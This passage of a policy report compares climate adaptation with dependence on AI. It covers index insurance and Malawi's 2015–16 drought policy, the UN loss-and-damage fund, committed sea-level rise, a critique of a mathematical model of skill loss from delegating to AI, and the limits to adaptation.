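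Gaming would be a greater problem than it is for drought, because dispatch managers control much of what the indicator measures. A farmer can exaggerate the damage to a field but cannot reduce the rainfall. If an Alert brings extra money, managers benefit from a bad drill. If it brings limits on AI, they benefit from coaching staff for the test or describing the AI as ordinary software. Outside examiners and unannounced drills would make gaming harder, but would divert some effort from answering real calls.

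It is also unclear which actions the trigger should start. Cash helps almost any household facing a drought, but the Anticipation Hub notes that the right action is often unclear when a hazard develops slowly. Somali herders in the 2021 drought also faced conflict, flash floods and disrupted markets, so some protective steps could have made matters worse. Cash alone would not restore a dispatcher's skill, but the service could pay for regular shifts without AI at the Warning stage and reserve more disruptive measures, such as hiring back staff or limiting the AI, for an Alert. A false alarm at the Warning stage would then cost little, as with the two-stage trigger in Bangladesh.

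If training a new dispatcher takes a year, waiting for an Alert could leave it too late, so the service would have to agree the budget and reserve training places beforehand. It is unknown whether practice shifts would restore enough skill. When several centres reach Warning, the service could test this by assigning the shifts to half of them by lottery and comparing the two groups' results in the next drill.

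## Index insurance, basis risk and loss-and-damage funds

Insurers can also use a trigger like the one in Niger's cash scheme. Index insurance, also called parametric insurance, pays when an agreed measure such as rainfall crosses a threshold, regardless of how much the policyholder has lost. Several African governments have bought it to cover drought. It is much less suited to sea-level rise. A new UN fund is meant to help with both hazards.

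### Why an index is fast and cheap

Under ordinary insurance, a farmer who loses a crop files a claim, and the insurer sends someone to establish the size and cause of the loss. The visit can cost a large part of what a small farm's crop was worth. With index insurance, the insurer checks the rainfall figure at the end of the season instead, so nobody has to visit and the insurer can pay within weeks.

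Reeves (2017) explains in *The wrong model for resilience* that an index is also meant to avoid two older problems of insurance. One is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the loss. A farmer cannot change the rainfall at a weather station, so careless farming does not bring a larger payment. The other is adverse selection, in which the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy.

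The drawback is basis risk, the chance that an index-based payment does not match the actual loss.

### A village of 100 farms

In a hypothetical village, 100 farms each insure a crop worth $100. The insurer pays every farm $100 if rainfall at the local weather station falls below a threshold. Three of the next ten seasons bring a drought, but during one of these droughts a storm soaks the station and misses most of the fields.

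| Seasons | Crops lost | Payments | Losses unpaid | Payments without loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 normal seasons | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 2 droughts that the station records | 160 | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 drought that the station misses | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 255 | 200 | 95 | 40 |

The insurer pays for 160 of the 255 lost crops, or 63%. Of the 95 unpaid losses, 60 come from the missed drought and 35 from pests, hail and local dry spells in normal seasons. Another 40 payments go to farms with a good harvest.

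Payouts total $20,000 a year, so each farm has to pay a premium of at least $20. Ordinary insurance would cover all 255 losses for $25.50 per farm a year, plus $7.65 if each inspection cost $30. Index insurance is cheaper partly because it saves on inspections and partly because it covers fewer losses.

A payment without a loss wastes some of the village's premiums, but an unpaid loss can do serious harm. An insured farm that loses its crop in the missed drought is $120 worse off that year, including the $20 premium, while an uninsured farm is $100 worse off. The insurance has made the worst year worse for a family with no savings. Reeves calls basis risk one of the major reasons index insurance for individual farmers has failed.

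The village could reduce the problem by collecting the payments jointly. In each recorded drought it would receive $10,000, give $8,000 to the 80 farms that lost their crops and keep $2,000. After two such droughts it would have $4,000, enough to cover 40 of the 95 unpaid losses. Neighbours usually know whose crop failed, although they may not agree. The reserve would be empty if the missed drought came first.

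Using an index for a larger area can make basis risk worse. Malawi's government once bought four years of drought cover based on a national average. According to Reeves, the scheme never paid out despite several droughts, because enough rain always fell elsewhere in the country.

### Malawi, 2015–16

Malawi tried again in 2015 with African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency whose insurance company sells drought policies to governments. ARC's model uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how far a typical crop's water needs were met, how many people the shortfall affects, and what it would cost to help them. Malawi paid $4.7 million for a policy that would cover a share of any modelled cost above $58.58 million, equivalent to about 1.39 million people affected. The maximum payout was $30 million.

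A severe drought followed. Malawi's president declared an emergency in April 2016, and in May a national assessment with UN support found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. ARC's model estimated 20,594, and Malawi received no payout. The model also placed those people in the centre of the country, although the south was worst affected.

African Risk Capacity (2016) traced the discrepancy to the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen. The satellite data agreed with Malawi's rain gauges, but fieldwork showed that many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety, which made up 60% of the maize planted, according to Reeves. Quick-ripening maize leaves less time for later rain to make up for a dry spell. With the crop assumption corrected, the model's count rose to about 2 million people, and ARC issued an amended policy that paid about $8.1 million.

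The payment arrived in January 2017, but Malawi's plan had assumed it would come in May 2016 so that food distribution could start by August. The government and its partners put the cost of the whole response at $395 million, and the payment covered about 2% of that.

The corrected count was still less than a third of the official one. The policy's terms imply a cost of about $42 per person, so 2 million people would cost $84 million, $26 million above the threshold. Malawi received a little under a third of that excess. At the same rate, a count of 6.5 million people would have triggered the maximum payout of $30 million. But the official count was broader, since it covered everyone who could not meet their food needs, including people whom floods and drought had already weakened in 2015 and people who could not afford maize after its price rose. Reeves considers the model's omission of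 these factors a flaw. An insurer could reply that it sold cover against one season's drought, not against hunger in general, though the government wanted to prevent hunger.

ARC maintained that its model was robust and only the input was wrong. According to VOA, it also rejected the findings of Reeves's report, which the charity ActionAid published. But the two sides agree about the maize. The modellers had fitted the crop assumption to past droughts while farmers were changing what they planted, and nobody noticed that the index was out of date until it failed.

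ARC had told ActionAid that it did not expect basis risk to be an issue at the national level. That is reasonable for local errors, such as a storm that misses some fields, because many of them cancel out across a country. But a wrong assumption about the main crop applies everywhere, so the errors it causes do not cancel out.

The case also showed a conflict between accuracy and speed. ARC had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. ARC said it had simply agreed to change the crop, but a senior official told ActionAid that ARC first refused a review and the government had to take its case to the board. Germany, one of ARC's main funders, opposed any precedent for negotiating payments after the conditions for them had not been met. A fund that pays when the index clearly misses a disaster would help, but someone would have to assess the losses, which index insurance is meant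 to avoid.

Malawi did not renew its policy for the next season. ARC had done better in 2014–15, when Mauritania, Niger and Senegal received $26 million after paying $8 million in premiums. ARC has since designed a policy for Malawi and Zambia that is meant to pay earlier. The Feinstein International Center's *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* assesses that policy.

### Why sea-level rise is harder to insure

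Malawi's policy had a faulty index, but drought itself is a suitable risk to insure. Drought may not occur in a given year, and it rarely hits every insured country at once, so premiums from countries with good rain can pay for losses in dry ones. Sea-level rise is less suitable because it is ongoing and affects most coasts at the same time.

If a house worth $100,000 has a 1% chance of being destroyed by a flood in any year, the expected loss is $1,000 a year, and with 30% added for the insurer's costs the premium is $1,300. The owner pays a small, certain sum to be covered against a large, unlikely loss. If instead the sea will certainly submerge the house in 50 years, the insurer has to collect the full $100,000 over that time, ignoring interest, plus 30% for its costs. Saving the money would be cheaper for the owner than paying $130,000 to get $100,000 back.

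Saving is practical only for owners who start early enough. At 3% interest, an owner needs to put aside about $890 a year if they start 50 years ahead, but about $8,700 a year if they start ten years ahead, which few could afford. Insurers usually sell cover for a year or a season at a time, so they can raise the price or withdraw as the water gets closer.

A loss that is certain to happen can still be insured. Life insurance works because nobody knows when a particular customer will die, and customers die at different times. Schäfer, Seck and colleagues (2023), in *Adressing Loss and Damage from Slow-Onset Processes*, report proposals to insure slow-onset processes in a similar way, with payments that are nearly certain and capital that builds up over decades. They consider such products extremely difficult to implement and expect rich countries would have to contribute much of the capital.

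The pace of sea-level rise is uncertain, and the losses that depend on it could be insured. The invented coastal town had a 60% chance of losing $300 million and a 40% chance of losing $550 million. It could save the $300 million it will need either way and insure the possible extra $250 million. The fair price of that cover is 0.4 × $250 million = $100 million. The town still pays $400 million on average, but it no longer risks a bill of $550 million.

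One proposal of this kind is a sea-level bond. Investors would put up money in advance and lose it to the insured party if the average sea level at official tide gauges passed a threshold. Investors far from the coast could carry the risk, which would partly solve the problem of everyone claiming at once. But Schäfer and colleagues describe the bond as only a concept and note that such bonds have strict terms and high fixed costs.

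Some prefer to cover the inevitable part of the loss with funds that build up money over many years. Fiji, for example, has a trust fund for relocating communities. The idea of sharing the cost internationally is older than the climate treaty. In 1991, the Alliance of Small Island States proposed an insurance pool to compensate victims of sea-level rise, which led to a reference to slow-onset processes in the treaty's preamble.

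### The UN loss-and-damage fund

More than 30 years later, the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD) has to address both kinds of hazard. During talks on its design, the United States proposed a separate sub-fund for slow-onset events such as sea-level rise, according to Climate Home's *Developing countries call for $100 billion loss and damage target*. The fund's start-up phase instead has a single call for requests. The FRLD offers grants of $5 million to $20 million and reserves at least half of the money for small island states and the least developed countries.

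The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD) still distinguishes extreme weather events from slow-onset events. A board paper defining the fund's terms describes extreme weather events as "single and discrete occurrences", such as hurricanes, floods, heatwaves and storm surges. For slow-onset events, it repeats the eight listed in the Cancun Agreements. Neither list includes drought, the hazard that index insurance covers best.

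By the time the Loss and Damage Fund's call for requests closed in June 2026, 119 countries had submitted 176 requests for a total of $2.8 billion. The fund's board had set aside $250 million. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that the board added $92 million in July. The fund can now meet about 12% of the amount requested. It had paid out nothing by late September, and the board is due to consider its first grants on 15–18 December.

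No published figure appears to exist for the share of these requests that concern slow-onset harm. In July the board asked its staff for a breakdown by theme, which may provide one. Hdidou (2026), in a blog post for the consultancy E Co., describes the four most advanced requests, worth $77.4 million, as hurricane recovery in Jamaica, flood response in Nigeria, and programmes covering several hazards in Côte d'Ivoire and Haiti. None is mainly about a slow-onset process, although the last two may include some. Four requests out of 176 are too few to estimate the share, and they may not be representative because they are the ones staff finished processing first.

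The fund's finances are poorly suited to slow-onset harm. Schäfer and colleagues report that participants at a 2023 UN dialogue said the fund would need to commit money for 30 to 40 years. But it may run out of capital by the end of 2027, according to a paper by the co-chairs of its board, cited in *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026). A government cannot plan the relocation of a coastal town over three decades with a single grant of at most $20 million.

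The fund's procedures, however, are poorly suited to sudden disasters. On 26 August 2026, an avalanche of rock and ice in the Himalayas caused flash floods that killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal. The government asked the fund for $20 million, the maximum for one project. Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) compares this with Nepal's estimate of $2.7 billion in damage and losses. The call for requests had already closed, so the board held its first extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million to test a way of accepting requests outside the normal period.

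Several developing countries wanted a permanent procedure. At the climate summit in Antalya in November, an early draft asked the board to prioritise rapid payments and to consider triggers for releasing money after "a climate-related extreme event". China wanted a deadline for this work so that the next disaster would not require another special meeting. The European Union objected that such detail amounted to micromanaging the board. The co-chairs removed the clause, and the final decision only encourages the board to learn from its start-up phase and its response at the extraordinary meeting (Hong, 2026, *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*).

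The deleted clause would not have directly helped with sea-level rise, because a trigger of that kind needs an event. That may not be a defect. A campaigner interviewed in Down To Earth's *'We cannot accept another slow, bureaucratic climate fund'* points out that countries can anticipate some slow-onset losses, whereas disasters need a rapid response. Months of review matter less for a relocation plan than for a flood. But both kinds of request draw on the same small fund, and another year of salt building up in the soil cannot justify an extraordinary meeting the way a disaster can. Without a reserved share, slow-onset requests could keep losing out to disaster requests even if no one decided against them.

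### Insuring against an AI outage

An index could also make some losses from dependence on AI easier to insure. For example, a hypothetical policy might pay a hospital $2,000 for every hour that its AI service is down, after the first four hours. An independent monitor would record the outage, and nobody would have to work out which patients were diagnosed late because of it.

Basis risk would again cause both overpayment and underpayment. A hospital whose staff can easily take over the AI's work would receive money for an outage that caused it little loss, while another would receive nothing if its AI stayed online but gave wrong answers all day.

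The index could also become outdated, as it did in Malawi when the maize gradually changed. Suppose $2,000 is a fair estimate of the cost of an hour's outage when the hospital buys the policy, because its doctors can still do most of the work unaided. If they gradually lose that skill over the next ten years and the cost rises to $8,000 an hour, the policy would cover only a quarter of the loss. Regular drills without AI would let the insurer update the figure.

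A greater difficulty is that many customers could claim at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of an outage that costs the insurer $1 million. Expected claims are $10 million a year, or $10,000 per hospital. If the outages are independent, more than 20 hospitals will claim in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million covers the claims in almost every year. If all the hospitals depend on the same AI supplier, there are no claims in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year the insurer owes $1 billion. If investors want 5% a year for keeping $1 billion available, this adds $50,000 to each hospital's premium, five times the expected claims.

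Insurers normally pass such risks on to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. ARC passed on more than half of its $192 million of drought risk in 2015–16. A reinsurer can balance African drought against unrelated risks such as Japanese earthquakes. It would have more trouble balancing an AI outage that hit hospitals, banks and factories on several continents in the same week. Covering customers of different AI suppliers would help only if the suppliers did not share data centres or an underlying model. Governments would probably pay for the largest outages, whether or not they had agreed to beforehand.

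### Insuring a region's jobs

A region could insure its employment in a similar way. Suppose it has 10,000 call centre jobs, and a policy pays $10,000 for every job below 9,000. If employment falls to 8,500, the region receives $5 million for retraining and income support.

The policy would pay out regardless of why jobs fell. This avoids having to estimate how much of the decline is due to AI, which is difficult, as the data on call centres show. But the policy would also pay out for a recession or for jobs that move abroad, which raises the premium. A worker who loses a job while the number of jobs in the region holds steady would receive nothing.

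The policy works only while the decline is uncertain. If everyone expects employment to fall to 6,000 within ten years, the insurer has to collect $30 million in premiums, or $3 million a year before costs, from a region whose industry is shrinking. The region would be paying for its own compensation, like the owner of the house that the sea will submerge. Pooling with other regions would help little if AI reduced the same jobs in all of them. A region could still insure against an unusually fast decline and save for the expected one.

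If such savings were funded from wages, contributions would shrink as jobs disappeared, just when claims were rising. A levy on AI use would raise more as more work was delegated to AI. Schäfer and colleagues point to existing oil pollution funds as models for making polluters contribute. An AI levy would not require proof that a particular company caused a particular job loss, but it would also fall on AI uses that eliminated no jobs.

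### Insurance and further dependence

Insurance can encourage the behaviour it covers. Reeves notes that many schemes for poor farmers are designed to do this, so that farmers take more "entrepreneurial" risks. Insurance did not cause the switch to quick-ripening maize in Malawi. The government and aid projects promoted the switch, and the farmers ActionAid interviewed knew nothing about the insurance policy.

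Index insurance against outages gives hospitals a better incentive to prepare than ordinary insurance does. Ordinary insurance pays a hospital less if it keeps enough skilled staff to cope, because its losses are smaller. An index policy pays that hospital the same $2,000 an hour as an unprepared one, so it keeps the full benefit of every loss it avoids.

But the hospital bears only part of the harm. Suppose that backup staff cost $500,000 a year, and that keeping them would save the hospital an average of $300,000 a year and prevent harm to patients worth another $400,000. Society would gain from keeping the staff, but the hospital would save money by dismissing them. Insurance may make dismissing them easier by protecting the hospital from bankruptcy in a long outage, though the problem would exist without it. The payout would go to the hospital rather than the patients, and it would not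 bring back the staff.

An insurer could make cover conditional on passing regular drills. ARC similarly releases money only after it has approved a government's plan for spending it. But an index insurer pays the same amount per hour whether or not the staff can cope, so it has little financial reason to insist on drills. A regulator would probably have to require them.

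## Committed change and irreversibility

Sea levels would keep rising for centuries even if every country stopped emitting greenhouse gases today. This is an example of committed change, meaning future change that past causes have already made unavoidable. Anyone deciding whether to defend a coast or leave it needs to know how much of the rise is committed and how much still depends on future emissions. A similar question for AI is what would still decline if people delegated nothing more to it from today.

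### Committed, irreversible and abrupt change

A change can be committed without being irreversible or abrupt, and the same holds for the other two.

Glaciers are an example of committed change. They are still adjusting to past warming, so the IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* projects that they will keep melting for decades or centuries.

Chen and colleagues call a change irreversible on a given time scale if recovery takes substantially longer than that. For climate projections, the time scale is decades to centuries. When permafrost (permanently frozen ground) thaws, it releases carbon that the soil will not regain for centuries. But much of this loss is not committed, because less warming would mean less thawing.

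A change is abrupt if it is much faster than the recent rate of change in the same part of the climate system. A large volcanic eruption would cool the planet abruptly, but the cooling would last only one to three years.

A change may be both abrupt and irreversible at a tipping point, a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises. Sometimes a growing pressure reaches a level at which the old state can no longer exist, as could happen to Atlantic Ocean circulation. In other cases a shock pushes the system out of a state that could have persisted, as a series of droughts might do to the Amazon rainforest. Chen and colleagues add that slow systems lag behind a fast-growing pressure. Warning signs may then fail, but the pressure may also exceed the threshold for a while without tipping the system.

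### Why the surface stops warming but the sea keeps rising

After net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, the surface temperature stays close to where it was when emissions stopped, because two slow ocean processes roughly cancel. The ocean keeps absorbing carbon dioxide from the air, which weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the surface. But its deeper water is also still warming, and as it warms it draws less heat away from the surface, leaving the surface warmer.

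Climate modellers use a standard experiment, described in *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024), to test how the temperature changes after emissions stop. They increase carbon dioxide in the air by 1% a year until total emissions reach 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, then set emissions to zero. The result depends on the model. In the scenarios of *Emulating an Integrated Assessment Model to Project Long-Term Emissions* (2026), which run to 2300, the temperature falls slightly after net zero, but the paper warns that other models could respond differently, especially while emissions of other greenhouse gases continue.

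Sea level does not settle in the same way, because it depends on how much heat the ocean and ice have absorbed. After the surface stops warming, it is still warmer than it used to be, so heat keeps moving into the deep ocean and the water keeps expanding. Ice sheets also keep melting while their surroundings are too warm, just as a block of ice melts in a room that stays at 20°C. At an illustrative rate of 1 mm a year, a melting ice sheet would raise the sea by 30 cm in 300 years without any further warming.

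### Sea level in 2050 and in 2,000 years

The table gives the IPCC's figures for sea-level rise at several dates. They come from its 2021 summary, except those for 2050, which come from its later synthesis report.

| Horizon | Very low emissions, or 1.5°C of warming | Very high emissions, or 5°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 0.15–0.23 m | 0.20–0.29 m |
| 2100 | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
| 2150 | 0.37–0.86 m | 0.98–1.88 m |
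| Over 2,000 years | 2–3 m | 19–22 m |

The first three rows are for emissions scenarios and use the 1995–2014 average as their baseline. The last row is for levels of warming, and the IPCC has low confidence in it. With 2°C of warming, the sea would rise 2 to 6 metres over 2,000 years. About 125,000 years ago, when the world was 0.5°C to 1.5°C warmer than in 1850–1900, the sea was probably 5 to 10 metres higher than today. The IPCC considers this consistent with its projections, in which the sea continues to rise after the first 2,000 years.

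How much emissions appear to matter depends on the time horizon. The last row shows that they matter enormously, but a reader who saw only the 2050 row, where the two ranges overlap, might conclude that they hardly matter. The last row, however, does not help an engineer designing a sea wall for the next 60 years. There is also a large gap between the last two rows. Palmer and Weeks (2024) point out in *The Need for Multi‐Century Projections of Sea Level Rise* that the IPCC's local projections end in 2150 and that its long-term commitments are for 2,000 and 10,000 years.

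*Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions* (Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues, October 2025) separates the effect of past emissions from that of future ones, though it does not revise the 2,000-year figures. The study used a simplified climate model to calculate the sea level in 2300 if all greenhouse gas emissions dropped to zero in a chosen year.

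| Emissions continue until | Rise by 2300 (median) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.29 m | 0.20–0.41 m |
| 2050, roughly current policies | 0.58 m | 0.41–0.88 m |
| 2090, roughly current policies | 1.08 m | 0.69–1.77 m |
| 2090, very stringent cuts | 0.44 m | 0.30–0.63 m |

Emissions up to 2020 account for only about a quarter of the 1.08 metres, so most of that rise is still avoidable. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how quickly the ice sheets will respond, and a simplified model can only reproduce the uncertainty in the studies used to calibrate it. The committed rise is about 10% above the global average for Pacific islands, whereas in Oslo the land is rising so fast that the sea would fall relative to the shore.

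### If people stopped delegating more to AI

If stopping adoption means that people keep delegating what they already delegate but add nothing new, human expertise could still decline in three ways: workers who already rely on AI would keep losing practice, older experts would keep retiring, and employers would still lack the people they did not train during the years of adoption. Switching off every AI system would end only the loss of practice.

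Suppose a profession takes in 100 people a year and each works for 30 years, so it has 3,000 members. Employers expect AI to do much of the junior work, so they halve the intake for five years, then change their minds and go back to hiring 100 a year. The profession has lost 5 × 50 = 250 people, or 2.5 of its 30 yearly cohorts.

| Years after the cut began | Missing from the whole profession | Missing from those with at least 20 years' experience |
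|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 of 3,000 (8%) | none |
| 15 | 250 of 3,000 (8%) | none |
| 25 | 250 of 3,000 (8%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| 35 | none | none |

The total shortfall stays at about 8% for about 25 years, until the small cohorts begin to retire. The shortage of senior people only starts 20 years after the cut began, 15 years after hiring returned to normal, and reaches 25%. If senior members train the juniors or check the AI's work, the worst effects of the five-year cut would come two decades later.

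This shortfall has remedies, unlike sea-level rise. The profession could hire 150 people a year for five years, which would restore the total but not replace the missing experience. Having everyone retire two and a half years later would fill the gap among senior members too. The profession could also recruit from abroad, unless other countries had made the same cut. The shortfall does harm only if the profession still needs 3,000 people. If AI has permanently taken over a tenth of the work, 2,750 may be enough.

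### A model of dependence on AI

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model of how skill and delegation affect each other. It has two variables, both between 0 and 1: human capability H and the share of tasks delegated to AI, D. The AI's capability, K, is fixed. The model consists of two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

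The first equation describes skill. People learn at a rate α, but only from tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and learn faster if they already know something. The small number ε lets them start again from nothing, for example through schooling. They forget at a rate β, and forget more the more they delegate. The second equation describes delegation, which grows when the AI is better than people (K > H) and when people copy one another. The strengths of these two effects are γ and δ. The baseline values are α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01.

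The first equation gives one estimate of how much capability would still be lost after delegation stops growing. Suppose a profession has a capability of 0.8 when delegation levels off at half of all tasks. With the baseline values, learning and forgetting balance at about 0.41, so the profession is committed to losing roughly half of its remaining capability. If delegation had stopped at 30% of tasks, capability would settle at about 0.75.

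When delegation is free to change, the model has two stable outcomes. People either keep their full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose all their skill. As long as K is below 1, the outcome they reach depends on where they start.

To find a critical level of AI capability (K), Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with random variation over 200 time steps. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90, and at 0.05 when K was 0.95. The drop was steepest at about 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. With other parameter values, the threshold was between about 0.82 and 0.92. In the equations, the skilled state disappears only when K reaches 1. The simulated people lose it at lower values of K because random setbacks push them out of it while it still exists, as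 droughts can do to the Amazon rainforest.

Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's scores on four tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Park and colleagues treat these values as upper limits because answering exam questions is only part of a doctor's or a lawyer's work. Taken literally, the values would mean that society passed the threshold more than three years ago.

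### How long recovery would take

Park and colleagues' own equation does not support their claim that complete dependence is practically irreversible and that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They put the time needed to regain half of full capability after AI is gone at 77.8 time units in the main text and about 2,000 in the supplement. Solving the equation gives about 78 units when starting from a capability of 0.01 and about 92 when starting from zero. The figure of 2,000 appears to assume that people keep learning at their initial, slowest rate, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns.

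With the model's baseline values, capability recovers faster than it declines. It takes about 146 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.01 under full delegation, and about 105 to return to 0.8 without AI. In this model, dependence lasts mainly because people keep delegating, not because they have become unable to learn.

Park and colleagues estimated different forgetting rates for different skills, such as 0.02 a week for colonoscopy and 0.002 a month for flying an airliner. If the model's rate of 0.03 per time unit has to match these, a unit lasts a week and a half for colonoscopy and 15 months for flying. Recovery in 78 units would then take about two years for the doctors and almost a century for the pilots. The second figure is absurd, since flight schools train new pilots in a few years. People can evidently learn a skill quickly and forget it slowly, so we can infer little from a forgetting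 rate about how long relearning would take.

### How far the data support the model

The forgetting rates come from four studies. Students who had used GPT-4 freely for four sessions scored 17% lower than others in an exam without it. After three months with AI, endoscopists in the Polish study found growths at a rate 21% lower than before. The other two studies concern drivers' use of satellite navigation and pilots' use of autopilots. In each case, Park and colleagues fitted one rate to one decline, and almost any curve can pass through two points. They also made some generous conversions, such as treating a 38% failure rate among pilots in a test as a 38% loss of skill.

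The paper then fits the first equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The equation explained 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. Two simpler kinds of curve fitted slightly better but needed 16 and 30 parameters, so the equation did better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. This is reasonably good evidence that scores fell more where internet use was higher, but weak evidence about AI, because most of the data predate chatbots and many other things changed in schools over those years.

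None of these data come from a population near the supposed threshold. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis". A test of the threshold would compare professions using AI systems of different quality, or follow people after they lose access to AI.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. With K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues present this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still have less than a third of their full skill. Requiring 40% raises it to 0.528. Frequent AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to practise. These results suggest that token practice may not be enough, though the exact amounts depend on the same untested equations.

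### Physical irreversibility and social lock-in

The sea keeps rising because the deep ocean holds heat that no law or payment can quickly remove. Dependence on AI, by contrast, is mostly a social lock-in, which people could reverse but find hard to reverse. A government can change a law, a company can pay to end a contract, and workers can retrain.

Committed change and irreversible change can overlap. Governments could lower the surface temperature by paying to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but the sea would respond much more slowly. Some social losses are also close to permanent. If the last people with a skill die without teaching it or writing it down, others may have to reinvent it.

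A difficult reversal is easily mistaken for an impossible one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that a loss is permanent. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why no realistic way to recover remains. For a lost medical skill, that would mean showing why retired doctors, foreign teachers, textbooks and recordings could not restore it.

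People may have the right to reverse a decision but be unable to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", rather than whether people have a nominal right to withdraw it. An organisation with full legal authority over an AI system may still be unable to stop using it if essential work depends on it and there is no alternative.

The hypothetical town council that replaced most of its officers with AI drafts shows the difference. Suppose its contract lets it cancel the service with 30 days' notice. It has kept three of its ten officers, and 60% of their unaided drafts are usable, down from 90%. If each officer writes as many drafts as before, the council can produce 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 usable drafts for every 10 × 0.9 = 9 it used to produce, or 20% of its former output. If hiring and training new officers takes 18 months, the council will build up a backlog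 of 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 months of work. Few councillors would vote for that, so the right to cancel gives them little power over the supplier.

An assessor could therefore record how long withdrawing from an AI system would take, what it would cost, and who has the right to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest ways to reduce the cost, including independent backup systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsals of the transition. These measures are cheapest to arrange before the skilled staff leave, which is a reason to set a limit well before any suspected threshold.

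### Skills that nobody needs any more

New technologies have been making skills obsolete for centuries, mostly without lasting harm. Few people can now shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and most would gain little from learning. On this view, a decline in unaided skill is a normal result of progress, and whether the decline is reversible doesn't matter.

Park and colleagues reply that earlier tools were narrow. A calculator is better than people at arithmetic, but arithmetic is a tiny part of their work, and they can use the time they save for something else. In a version of the model with two skills, people who delegate one skill and put all the freed time into the other become slightly more capable overall. When AI becomes good at both, both skills collapse. AI covers far more kinds of work than a calculator, so past experience is a less reliable guide. But the simulation adds little to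 that argument, because the collapse follows from equations in which people delegate whatever AI does well. Park and colleagues' explanation of why calculators are safe also relies on the breadth of a technology, yet their published equations contain no term for it.

A better reply is that the harm depends on what people still need the skill for. Farriers could disappear from most towns because nobody needed them to supervise cars, and a driver whose car broke down could take a bus. A doctor's ability to read a scan is different if hospitals rely on it to catch an AI's mistakes or to keep working during an outage. Kulveit and colleagues would add a third use, since workers have some influence over an employer who needs their skills. The objection is therefore right about many skills, perhaps most. An assessor could leave those out and track the skills people would need to check an AI system,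 replace it, or bargain with whoever controls it.

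## Soft and hard limits to adaptation

Some sea-level rise is already unavoidable, so coastal towns have to adapt by building walls, raising houses or moving people. Climate assessors call the point at which such measures stop being enough an adaptation limit. They distinguish soft limits, which could move, from hard limits, which cannot. This distinction could help assessors judge how far schools, employers and governments can adjust to AI.

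### Whose aims, which risks, what options

The IPCC glossary *Annex I* (2023) defines an adaptation limit as the point where adaptive action can no longer protect an actor's objectives, or a system's needs, from intolerable risks. The limit is hard if no adaptive action could avoid those risks, and soft if options may exist but are not currently available.

The limit to adaptation depends on whose objectives an assessor considers. If a street is about to be lost to the sea, a family that wants to keep its house there has reached a limit, but a town council that wants to keep its residents can still rehouse the family two kilometres inland. Richard Klein, who helped develop the definition, notes that limits differ between households, communities, sectors and countries, according to PreventionWeb.

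Whether a risk is "intolerable" is also a judgement. *Understanding and Reducing Loss and Damage Associated with Adaptation Limits* (Dow and Berkhout, 2013) borrows a scale from research on risk. People consider a risk acceptable if it is too low to need further effort, and tolerable if the activity is worth pursuing but requires precautions. A risk is intolerable if, despite adaptation, it violates a socially negotiated norm, such as access to safe drinking water, or a value, such as the survival of a culture.

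Calling an option "available" involves an unstated third choice about who must be able to use it, because an option can exist without being open to everyone. Builders can put a house on stilts, but a tenant may lack the landlord's permission and an owner may lack the money.

A limit also differs from an adaptation gap, which is how far a society has fallen short of the adaptation goal it set. A city that planned a three-metre sea wall and has built two metres has a gap. It has reached a limit only if it cannot build the rest or find another way to protect its residents.

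### Limits set by values and institutions

Dow, Berkhout and other researchers defined limits to adaptation by what a particular actor is trying to protect, whereas earlier research mostly looked for fixed biological, economic or technological thresholds. The IPCC adopted their definition in 2014. In one of their examples, heat interferes with the pollination of rice in South Asia. A farmer who wants to keep growing rice reaches a limit when no variety or planting date produces a worthwhile harvest, but one who mainly wants to feed a family could switch crops and reach a limit later, or never.

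An actor who reaches a limit can give up the objective, change their way of life, or stay and suffer increasing losses. Dow and Berkhout describe an island farmer whose fields are turning salty. If there is other work nearby, the household can stop farming and stay in its community. Otherwise it may have to move, losing the community but perhaps gaining better schools and health care. A household that can do neither stays and loses its crops, food and income. Even the better outcomes involve some loss, often without compensation.

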